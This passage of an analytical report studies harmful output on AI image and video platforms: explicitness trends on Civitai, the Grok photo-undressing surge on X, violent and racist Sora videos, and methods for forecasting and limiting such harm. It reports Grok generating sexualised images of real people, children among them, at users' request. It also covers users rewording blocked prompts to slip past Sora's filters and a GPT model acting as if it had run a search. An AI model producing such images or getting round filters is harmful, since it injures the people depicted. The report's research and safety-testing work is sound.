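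Pixiv's pictures became less varied at the same time. Wei and Tyson measured how unevenly artists used the site's subject tags with a Gini index, which is 0 if every tag is equally common and approaches 1 if a few tags account for nearly all uses. The index rose from 0.85 in October 2022 to 0.90 in April 2023, but it didn't rise among works without tags for female characters. So adult content and sameness grew together, as people made more pictures of the same kind. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues noticed that a preference for explicit content also accompanied a narrowing of subject matter in Civitai's prompts. The records from Artbreeder and Civitai may therefore be compatible, since a site could become more explicit while each picture on it became more typical.

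The only record from Twitter is a snapshot. *TWIGMA* (2023), a collection of AI pictures from the site, contains many explicit ones, some with high numbers of likes and retweets. Among that many explicit pictures, some would be expected to be popular, so this doesn't show that explicit pictures got more likes and retweets than others.

### Records that would settle the matter

To distinguish drift from a change in a site's users, researchers would need to know which picture each picture came from, how often the site showed it, and how extreme it was on a stated scale. Artbreeder's records include lineages and Civitai's include ratings, but neither study had data on how often people saw each picture.

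Without view counts, high engagement may reflect how often the site showed a picture rather than how much viewers liked it. Suppose an explicit picture gets 200 likes from 10,000 views and a tame one gets 100 likes from 1,000. Viewers were five times as likely to like the tame picture, but the explicit one got more likes because the site showed it more, perhaps because of a few early reactions. View counts would allow a comparison of likes per view, but the feed also affects who sees each picture, and people who see explicit pictures on Civitai have mostly chosen to. To measure taste separately from ranking, a site could fill a small fraction of its slots at random from the pictures each viewer has agreed to see, and record reactions in those slots.

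Researchers could apply the Price equation if they had lineages and scores, ideally from records that include the versions people generated and threw away. Civitai already has some of the features needed. Its remix button starts a new item from an existing one, and since October 2026 the site has offered branching picture stories in which anyone can propose the next chapter.

Wagner and Cetinic have already scored a sample of 40,636 pictures from 2023 and 2024 for the age and gender of the people shown. A useful test, which needs no new records, would be to run a single unchanging classifier for explicitness over the same pictures, ideally with separate scores for sex and violence. From late 2023 on, the sample contains several hundred to several thousand pictures a month, enough to detect a rise of 27 points easily. If the new scores stayed level while Civitai's own ratings climbed, the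 climb would reflect a change in how the site rates pictures rather than in the pictures themselves.

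## Two case reports: Grok's image edits and the Sora app

The share of Civitai's pictures rated unsafe climbed for nine months, long enough for the site's users, generators and ratings to change. Two later episodes took days or weeks, and each followed a product change with a known date. On X, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to sexualise photographs of strangers. On OpenAI's Sora app, people made videos, some violent or racist, of dead people and celebrities.

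Most of the evidence on Grok's image edits and the Sora app consists of case reports, in roughly the medical sense of detailed accounts of one event that someone noticed because it went badly. A case report can prove that a harm is possible and show how quickly it arrived and its minimum size. It can't show how often such releases go wrong, because nobody writes up the launches where nothing happened. There is also no version of X without the image tool to compare with.

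### Grok on X

xAI owns X as well as Grok, and Grok has an account there that answers anyone who mentions it. If somebody replies to a photograph with a request to alter it, the altered picture appears in public under the original. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that abusers used to need several steps: finding a tool, collecting photographs of the target, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere. On X, a single reply did all of this.

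People had been using Grok to undress women in photos on a small scale for months. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that users were replying to women's photos with requests to undress them, and that Grok often responded with pictures of the women in underwear or swimwear. In August, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult images to Grok's own website. Requests to undress people on X grew through December, according to the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Late that month, xAI gave Grok new image-editing abilities, and on 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls.

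The surge began on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). A Guardian analysis put the peak at 199,612 requests on 2 January. Grok was posting about 490,000 images a day on average, so either the Guardian's count covers only part of the traffic or many requests produced several images.

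Reports of images showing injury and humiliation followed. A comment published by the University of Oxford describes images of women tied up, gagged or covered in blood, and sexual images of children as young as eleven. In a "subtrend" that Futurism (2026) dates to 7 January, users added Nazi symbols to sexualised pictures of women, including a Holocaust survivor.

X restricted Grok's image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January (8 January in the United States). On 14 January it said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website.

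The people pictured are harmed even if no one believes the images are real. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people affected by image-based sexual abuse, who described distress, isolation and broken relationships. Victims on X also had poor ways to get pictures taken down. In an earlier audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported images to X as non-consensual nudity and none were removed within three weeks, while copyright complaints got similar images removed quickly.

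French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. On 12 January Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began an inquiry into X. California's attorney general followed on 14 January. The European Commission then opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. By early December 2026 the Commission had not reached a decision. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X's three annual risk reports under that law never assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

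The court cases are at an early stage too. A federal judge in California refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women whom Grok users had depicted, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In September 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota declined to suspend a state ban on "nudification" tools while xAI challenges it, according to Klasfeld (2026), *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*. xAI has also sued one of its users for making sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect in the first week of December.

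### How researchers counted the images

The best-known estimate, three million sexualised images, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January and used AI tools to classify them. An image counted as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The sample contained 12,995 such images, or 65%, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok had posted about 4.6 million images in that period, so each sampled image represented about 231 images, which gives an estimated total of 3,002,712.

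The estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children comes from the same multiplication but is based on only 101 sampled images. Sampling error alone could easily move it to 19,000 or 28,000, but would move the three million estimate by only about 1%. Classifier errors could matter more for both estimates, especially errors in judging whether someone in a generated picture is 17 or 19.

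Conger and colleagues, at The New York Times, used a much larger sample and a narrower definition. They took 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, used one AI model to find those containing women and another to judge whether these were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% were sexual images of women, and applied that share to all 4.4 million images from the nine days to get 1.8 million.

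| Who counted | Images examined | Dates | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| Oh | One day's output | Early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% |

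Bouchaud, who wrote *Grok Unleashed* (2026), worked for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports independent researcher Genevieve Oh's count of about 6,700 images an hour, and TechSpot gives her percentage.

Much of the gap between 1.8 million and three million arises because the lower estimate covers only images of women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women. If the same held for CCDH's images, about 2.4 million of them would show women, and the rest of the gap would come from The New York Times's stricter test. The daily totals are also fairly close, at about 160,000 sexualised images for Oh, 200,000 for Conger and colleagues and 270,000 for CCDH.

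None of these figures counts non-consensual images. CCDH cautioned that it had not looked at the original photographs or the requests and had not determined consent, according to Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the pictures showed adult performers who had requested edits to their own photos. Many showed strangers, but nobody has estimated how many people were depicted.

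### Escalation, or demand that was already there

If requests escalated along lineages, the early images should be mild, the later ones stronger, and the strongest should come from pictures that someone had already altered. If xAI instead removed a barrier to existing demand, strong requests should appear almost at once, start from ordinary photographs, and move elsewhere when the barrier returns.

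The images Bouchaud collected from Christmas to New Year's Day already included sexualised pictures of children, Nazi symbols and scenes of executions by the Islamic State group. The share of sexualised images doesn't seem to have risen afterwards. The table's figures, which rise from 53% to 85%, use different definitions and so don't establish an escalation. The closest comparison is between the 43% of images in Bouchaud's sample that showed women in minimal attire and The New York Times's 41% for the following week. The number of images had meanwhile risen enormously. This suggests that volume grew while the share held steady, though Bouchaud's sample overlaps with the first days of the surge and may be weighted toward them.

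Most of the images also seem to have been made by editing an ordinary photograph once. Of the posts mentioning Grok that Bouchaud collected, 95% were replies, and nearly all of those were to someone else's post. (These figures include people who only wanted a question answered.) Bouchaud describes one case in which several users separately asked Grok to alter the same teenager's picture. Some of the requests were mocking and others sexually abusive, and Grok fulfilled them all. As on Sora, users mostly altered the original rather than one another's versions.

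Under the worked example's assumptions, a remix inherits most of its source's intensity and then shifts a little. On X, the intensity came from the user's request, so one short sentence could turn a holiday photo into a sexual image without any earlier remixes.

Plenty of evidence shows that the demand existed before. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* describes accounts on X that advertised, ranked and ran competitions for other nudification services. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual videos, held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok outside X and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. It isn't clear how representative those conversations were, but they were far more explicit than the pictures on X, despite having no feed, no likes and hardly any audience. So people can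 want very explicit images without engagement pushing them toward such images.

The number of images jumped only after Musk's posts, although Grok had complied with some of these requests since May and the new editing abilities arrived before New Year's Eve. The removed barrier therefore doesn't explain the timing. People also needed to learn that the tool existed and that others were using it openly. 404 Media called the episode an escalation of a long-standing practice, and the scale did grow. The episode probably also drew in new kinds of people, since someone who would never visit a nudification site can join in a running joke.

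Requests to Grok were public, so anyone who saw an altered picture could also see the wording that had produced it and easily reuse it on another photograph. People therefore copied each other's requests but applied them to new pictures. The requests could have escalated as each user added something to the wording they had seen, and the Nazi subtrend of 7 January may have spread this way. The counts above can't test this, because they come from classifying images, not from tracing which requests were copied from which.

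Two other explanations also fit the grim reports of early January. With 14 times as many images, rare kinds would turn up 14 times as often even if nobody's taste had changed. The mix of users may also have changed. By the Guardian's count, requests peaked on 2 January, a week before X introduced any limit, which suggests that people were tiring of the joke. If casual users lost interest first, the remaining users would have been those who wanted harsher images, and the average request would have become more extreme without any individual escalating.

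### After the limits

The return of the barrier gives a rough test of its effect. By 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. X didn't announce its block on revealing clothing until 14 January, so the fall may reflect unannounced safeguards, the restriction to subscribers or fading interest. The data can't separate these causes. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* had predicted that the requests would probably peter out anyway.

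Grok was still making sexualised images of real people in February and March. Fontana and colleagues sampled two million public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised images of a real person made at a user's request, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the 50,041. The daily share fluctuated, mostly in the low single digits, with no single burst. The researchers had no earlier sample to compare with, so they couldn't say whether the problem was shrinking. Their definition is also much narrower than "minimal attire", so the 3% isn't comparable with the earlier figures, which fell from 53% to under 10%.

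Repeat users produced a disproportionate share of the abuse in this period. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. The 170 users who made at least two each accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. About 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women or girls. Roughly a quarter were private individuals, although the model was poor at distinguishing them from minor online celebrities. Users claimed to be the person pictured in only 57 cases.

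Fontana and colleagues describe much of this as "incremental" editing, which suggests drift. In three-quarters of the conversations, users asked for at least two kinds of change, such as more revealing clothes and a different pose. But one request can include several changes, so this doesn't show that each picture was more explicit than the one before. Some users did return to ask for something stronger after an unsatisfying result. Comparing the first and later requests of the 170 repeat requesters would be a better test and would need no new data. If the later requests were more explicit, that would be evidence of individual escalation, and if not, it would suggest that these users arrived knowing what they wanted.

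The limits seem to have shifted demand as well as reduced it. Conger and colleagues found that in late January Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. That resembles Zuckerberg's claim that interest gathers just short of any limit, although Grok may have substituted the swimsuits for what users wanted. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities on Grok's website in June.

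### Who gained from the attention

X pays some subscribers based on the engagement their posts attract, so money could have driven the wave. Adult performers joined the trend for publicity. One of them, Sophie Rain, received 30 million impressions on 2 January for posts in which she used Grok on her own pictures, according to esports.gg's *How “Hey Grok” turned X’s AI into a sexualized free-for-all*. That was the peak day, and many people presumably learned from posts like hers what Grok would do.

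But most people who made the images could not have earned anything from X for them. Verified accounts, nearly all of them paying subscribers, made only 22% of Grok's images before the 9 January restriction. Payment may have helped advertise the practice, but for about four-fifths of the images the reward must have been something else, such as amusement, approval from other users or the humiliation itself.

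The company had its own incentives. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports, citing two former employees, that xAI asked staff to sign a waiver, which led some of them to suspect that the company would now produce anything that kept users. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and a Le Monde article on French prosecutors who suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. On 6 January X's head of product announced that engagement over the previous four days had been the highest in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and the United States captured Venezuela's president during the same days, so the record can't be credited to Grok.

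The role of X's ranked feed is still unknown. No one has published how many views the altered pictures got, or whether the more explicit ones were viewed more. Without those figures, the selection term in the Price equation can't be estimated, and the episode can't show that engagement favoured extreme images over mild ones.

### The Sora app

OpenAI's Sora app gave people fewer ways to use a stranger's face. It opened on 30 September 2025 to invited iPhone users and included "cameos", recorded likenesses that their owners could allow others to put into videos. It passed a million downloads in five days, according to *Dream machine* (2026), a history of the AI video business. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, let everyone use his cameo, and the early feed was full of videos of him. One popular clip showed him stealing graphics chips from a shop.

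OpenAI's rules barred users from depicting living public figures who hadn't recorded a cameo, but allowed "historical figures". Within days users were making videos of Michael Jackson, Stephen Hawking, Robin Williams and Martin Luther King Jr. Williams's daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. Some of the King videos were racist. On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate jointly announced that the company had paused all depictions of him, and that representatives of other recently dead people could ask for the same. Four days later, after the actor Bryan Cranston found his likeness in videos he hadn't agreed to, OpenAI said it had strengthened its protections for living performers too.

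OpenAI's approach to copyright also changed in response to complaints. At launch, film studios and other owners had to ask OpenAI to exclude their characters. On 3 October Altman promised them more control, closer to the rule for living people, whose permission was required.

Drift doesn't explain the King videos well. The rules blocked videos of living people but allowed videos of the dead from the first day, so users didn't need to progress from gentle jokes about the living to cruel ones about the dead. Part of the humour presumably came from putting a dignified person into an undignified scene, which would make the most revered figures, like King, the best material even without any escalation from one remix to the next.

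Violent material appeared just as quickly. *Dream machine* cites a Guardian article of 4 October, four days after launch, on violent and racist videos in the app. Four days is enough time for several rounds of remixing, but also for many people to try whatever they had in mind.

The Sora records that Yang and colleagues studied can't settle the question, because they leave out inaccessible videos and don't rate the rest for violence. Popularity is also hard to judge from the feed's early days. Altman wrote on 3 October that people were making far more videos than expected, many of them for very small audiences. A ranked feed does little to select among clips that only a few friends see.

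Unlike X, Sora did not pay people by the view, though anyone could repost a clip to a site that did. Its remix button instead favoured ideas that others could reuse, which may be why videos of famous people in absurd scenes did so well. The people who made the King videos were probably imitating a format, as Grok users imitated a request, and a format can spread widely without its later versions becoming crueller.

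Downloads of the app then fell over the winter, according to the analytics firm Appfigures. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and it did so the following month. The company said that demand for computing power was growing and that it wanted the team to concentrate on simulating the physical world, research meant to help robots. It didn't cite harmful videos as a reason, so the closure isn't evidence that content had become unmanageable. The closure ended the only large public experiment with a feed ranked partly by expected remixing, which had lasted about seven months. If OpenAI kept its moderation records, the share of videos blocked or removed at each step in a chain of remixes would show whether later remixes broke its rules more often than the originals.

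## Forecasting harm from deployed generators

OpenAI hasn't released Sora's moderation records, but it published test results the day the app opened. The tests follow the method developers usually use to estimate harm before a release. Testers write requests meant to produce forbidden content, and the developer measures how often bad outputs get past the safeguards. Multiplying that rate by the number of such requests expected from real users gives a forecast. OpenAI published the rate but no estimate of the number of requests.

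OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a test of the filters that scan the generator's video frames, captions and audio transcripts. OpenAI took thousands of prompts from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and ran them through a version of the generator that doesn't refuse requests. It then graded the videos and checked how many of the unsafe ones the filters caught.

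### Sora's test results and later reports

Three groups soon published examples of what got through. In *OpenAI’s Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) gave the app 20 recent false news claims for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. For *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025), the campaign group Ekō opened accounts as teenagers, made 22 harmful videos and looked at what the feed recommended. In *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled*, 404 Media reported finding accounts on X and TikTok that specialised in one kind of violence.

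| Category in OpenAI's tests | Unsafe videos caught | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | Dozens of strangulation videos from one account (404 Media), school-shooting roleplay (Ekō) |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | Videos suggesting self-harm, made from teenagers' accounts (Ekō) |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | Antisemitic and racist clips in teenagers' feeds (Ekō) |
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | Simulated sexual violence in teenagers' feeds (Ekō) |
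| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | Nothing comparable |
| Political persuasion | 95.52% | Nothing comparable |
| No category | No figure | Videos for 16 of 20 false news claims (Rubinson and Chomnalez) |

These reports are consistent with the test results. Suppose people request a million videos a day, and one in a hundred would contain gore without filters. Filters that miss 4.9% of the gory videos would let through 490 a day. Dozens of strangulation clips over several weeks are well within what OpenAI's own figure implies. If one request in twenty were for gore, the same filters would let through 2,450 a day, so a forecast depends at least as much on what people ask for as on how well the filters work.

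The bottom row is a more serious problem for the method. The videos of Martin Luther King Jr. caused one of the app's biggest public embarrassments. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, reports that OpenAI paused them after complaints from his daughter. OpenAI's rules allowed depictions of historical figures, so a test of how well the filters enforced those rules couldn't have counted the videos as failures.

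People also try again when a filter blocks them. On the first attempt, Sora made 11 of the 20 videos NewsGuard requested, and it made five more after the testers reworded the request up to twice. If each attempt at a gory video independently had a 4.9% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one.

OpenAI's more recent results are easier to interpret. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that adversarial prompts led to an unsafe image reaching the user 1.09% of the time, and 0.64% of the time for violence and gore. It cautions that such prompts don't appear in real traffic at the same rate as in the test. The violence figure is far lower than Sora's mostly because it is a share of all violence prompts, while the Sora test counted only unsafe cases. In the image test, 83.1% of the violence prompts produced a harmless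 picture, 16.3% produced something that the safeguards blocked, and 0.64% got through. Among the unsafe cases alone, the safeguards stopped about 96%, close to Sora's 95%.

### What people predicted about Grok

Public warnings about Grok identified the right danger but did not quantify it. In August 2025, fifteen groups wrote to American regulators about Grok's new video feature, which had a "Spicy" setting. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025) noted that the setting wasn't available for real photos that users uploaded, but warned that xAI could easily lift that limit at any time and that a flood of non-consensual deepfakes would follow.

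The flood came four and a half months later, through Grok's account on X rather than the video feature. In *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, Winters (2026) pointed out that the earlier app had made real photos harder to use and called the outcome foreseeable. The Washington Post reported that safety staff at X had also repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities.

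The closest thing to a test result is an estimate in the same report. A person who worked on Grok's image generator often saw requests to undress someone from the spring of 2025 onward and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. If this one worker's impression is roughly right, more testing of the generator would have added little. Full compliance would have produced only a ninth more of these images, but Grok's image output rose about 14-fold around New Year. The increase must have come mostly from more requests, which tests of the generator don't measure.

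### When a release changes the requests

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative when it alters the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers likely to default. The high rate can itself make default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) considers the reverse, in which a model that offers cheaper loans enables some risky-looking borrowers to repay. In both cases, records collected under the old model are a poor guide to outcomes under a new one.

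The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, to represent the data that someone would encounter after deploying a model with settings *θ*. The theory concerns models that make predictions about people, which describes a ranked feed better than a generator, but the notation works for both. If *θ* stands for a generator together with its safeguards, price and remix button, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the mix of requests that users send after its release. Developers test on requests from an earlier product, $\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{old}})$, or on requests invented by testers, but the harm depends on $\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{new}})$, which doesn't exist until the release.

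Filters also change what people ask for. On 10 October 2025, NewsGuard's testers couldn't get a video of Volodymyr Zelensky by using his name, so they asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief" and got videos resembling him. The same wording failed on 15 and 16 October, presumably because OpenAI had blocked it, so test results from either week would have been a poor guide to the other.

The usual response is to keep updating the model as new data arrive, in the hope of reaching an equilibrium where its predictions are accurate under the conditions it creates. A developer would do this by retesting on the latest requests until the forecast matches the actual rate. The forecast can be accurate even when the generator produces a very large number of harmful images. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, where the model adapts to the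 data, from steering, where it changes the data. Learning would improve the forecast, but reducing the harm would require steering, such as removing a remix button or blocking a popular request.

The best evidence on how much requests shift between releases comes from text chat. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often the reply fell into any of 20 categories of bad behaviour. They then compared this forecast with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

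For behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Tests built from difficult prompts cover only some of the categories, and on those the replay was right 92% of the time, against 54% for the tests. The replay predicted the size of changes less reliably. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Overall, assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous release was about as accurate as the replay.

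Williams and colleagues then separated two sources of error, the shift in what users asked and the differences between the replay and the real product. If the replay had matched the product, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. This weakens the case for expecting requests to change drastically with each release. But the study used private text conversations, where users had no feed and no one to imitate. Letting anyone edit a stranger's photo in a public reply is also a sudden change in what a model can do, and the researchers warn that their results don't show the method would still work after such a change.

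Outsiders without access to company records can also use the replay method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent traffic. In a similar analysis on its alignment blog, OpenAI found that 95% of forecasts based on WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Nobody seems to have built an equivalent public collection of image or video requests, although requests to Grok on X were public.

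### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

Even if requests stay the same, a small test can miss failures that appear at full scale. A generator that fails once in 10,000 attempts will probably show no failures in a test of 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test prompt produces the bad output, called its elicitation probability, which gives more information than recording only whether the output appeared. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few prompts have much higher ones and account for much of the risk.

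Their method relies on a pattern in which the risk of the riskiest prompt rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 attempts (1 in 10⁴) and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 1,000 (1 in 10³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and under this pattern it shrinks by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then work about once in 180 attempts, the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 49, and the riskiest of a million about once in 18. Mathematically, the negative logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues estimate the law from the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

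Researchers tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would still find the forecast useful.

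The method corrects for volume, since the riskiest prompt gets riskier as the number of prompts grows, just as the most intense clip got more intense with more clips in the theory section. It doesn't correct for drift, because Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, though they acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model may adapt. If remixing makes requests riskier over time, the whole set of prompts shifts and the forecast will be too low.

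### Ten days of imitation

A simple example shows how much the assumption of unchanging requests can matter. Suppose a generator produces a million outputs a day and a pre-release test correctly finds that 0.1% of them break a rule. If nothing changes, that is 1,000 bad items a day. Now suppose that people who see bad items imitate them, so that the share of bad items grows by half each day while the total stays the same. After ten days the daily number is

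$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 1.5^{10} \approx 57{,}700$$

Growth like that can't continue indefinitely, because only so many people want to make such items. If the share can't exceed 2%, the number stops at 20,000. This version has the share growing at full speed until it reaches the limit, but it may be more realistic for growth to slow gradually as fewer people remain who want to join in, as in the standard S-shaped curve for epidemics. The last column of the table assumes this gradual slowing, with the same 2% limit.

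| Day | No imitation | Growth without a ceiling | Growth that stops at 2% | Growth that slows toward 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,460 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,380 | 3,380 | 3,020 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 7,590 | 7,590 | 5,710 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 57,700 | 20,000 | 15,000 |

The growth rate matters more than the initial rate that companies measure. If the test was wrong by a factor of two, every figure in the table before the ceiling would be wrong by the same factor. Without a ceiling, there would be 13,800 bad items on day ten if the share grew by 30% a day instead of 50%, and about 202,000 if it grew by 70%.

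To estimate growth in bad outputs, a platform needs a large random sample of each day's outputs. If 0.1% of outputs are bad, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten, and an increase to 15 the next day could easily be chance. In a sample of 100,000, an increase from 100 to 150 would be clear. With the smaller sample, the platform would have to wait about three days to be confident of the increase.

The ceiling on harmful remixing is harder to estimate, because growth that will stop suddenly can look the same in the first week as growth that won't. The most useful early sign is who makes the harmful items. If most come from people doing it for the first time, the practice is still spreading, and if the same accounts keep returning, it is probably near its limit. A platform also needs to know how many harmful requests reuse the wording of earlier ones, because a news event can cause the same growth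 without any imitation. Views matter too, since people can imitate only what the feed shows them.

The example also keeps the total number of outputs fixed, but Grok's total rose 14-fold while the share of sexualised images seems to have stayed near half. A forecaster who tracked only the share would have missed the increase.

### Ways to include the loop in a forecast

Before release, developers could test for some of this by having participants remix clips with the new generator, having others choose which versions to continue from, and repeating the process for several steps. A parallel group would continue from versions picked at random. The random group would show what the generator does by itself, and the difference between the groups would show how much people's choices add. The trial needs several steps because a single one can mislead, as when two language models swapped places on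 toxicity within nine steps. A trial with 40 starting clips, five steps and ten people per clip at each step would need 2,000 sessions. At ten minutes each, that is about 330 hours of paid time, and the random group would double it, which is still cheap for a large company.

The main weakness of testing with paid participants is that they have no followers to impress and no time to develop a trend. Researchers also can't ask them to undress strangers in images, so they would have to use milder stand-ins, such as putting consenting models in swimwear, and hope the results carry over.

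Staged release avoids both problems by testing the real product with a limited group of real users. OpenAI initially limited Sora 2 to invited users, blocked all video uploads, and restricted uploads of images of realistic people. To learn about drift during a staged release, a developer would have to track lineages of remixes and compare the share of blocked requests at each step. Staging would delay the full launch, and the company could lose users if rivals don't wait. It also exposes the first users, and anyone they depict, to whatever goes wrong.

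A first release stage with no surge in harmful use is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that in any week one user in 50,000 hits on an idea that others will copy. A stage with 10,000 users would have no such idea in about four weeks out of five, while a product with ten million users would have about 200 a week. Grok complied with some requests to undress people in images for about seven months before such requests surged. The surge began when the platform's owner, whom no reasonable trial group would have included, joined in.

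Simulated audiences are cheaper still and can run thousands of steps overnight, but they probably understate demand for violent and sexual content because the models playing the audience have safeguards. Starting a chain with real requests avoids this problem only until a simulated user must decide what to ask next. In preliminary work, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns of a conversation didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. This may not apply to remixing, in which people copy one another rather than talk alone to a chatbot.

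Forecasters can also look at how a group of similar past releases, called a reference class, turned out and treat the new release as a typical member. This takes little beyond the time needed to assemble the group, and the outcomes already include the effects of imitation, fatigue and moderation, so nobody has to model them. Suppose that of 20 comparable launches, 18 produced about as much harm as forecast from test rates and two produced 14 times as much. Average harm would be 2.3 times the forecast, but no single launch would be close to that average. A developer should then plan for a one-in-ten chance of far more harm than forecast instead of multiplying every forecast by 2.3. Nobody has a list like this, because the known cases are the ones that went badly enough to make the news, companies rarely publish their forecasts, and each count of harmful items uses its own definition.

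The remaining approach is to decide in advance what would prove the forecast wrong. A tripwire does this by attaching a limit and a response to a measurement. For example, a company could commit to suspending any type of request whose share grows by 30% or more a day for three days running. In the example without a ceiling, this rule would trigger a suspension at the end of day three, after about 7,100 bad items. If the company took another day to act, the total would reach about 12,200, compared with 170,000 over ten days without a tripwire.

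A company running tripwires has to classify requests continuously and deal with false alarms. If it follows 500 types of request and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, it will get a false alarm about every two days. New kinds of request may also fall outside every type on the list. Grouping requests by similar wording, instead of by harm, would help catch these, because people on X copied one another's phrases. A tripwire can also fire too late. Requests on X peaked about two days after the surge began, so a rule that needed three days of growth would have fired around the peak. Hourly counts would have been much better. For an even earlier signal, Jones and colleagues suggest tracking how close live requests come to producing a bad output, before one does.

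A tripwire also has to bind people who may not want to act on it. During the surge, figures that should have caused alarm looked like success. Musk posted about Grok's heavy growth in usage, and average daily downloads of its app rose 72% between 1 and 19 January compared with the same period in December, according to The Washington Post. The person who can suspend a feature should therefore probably not be the one responsible for its growth.

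### What the law asks for

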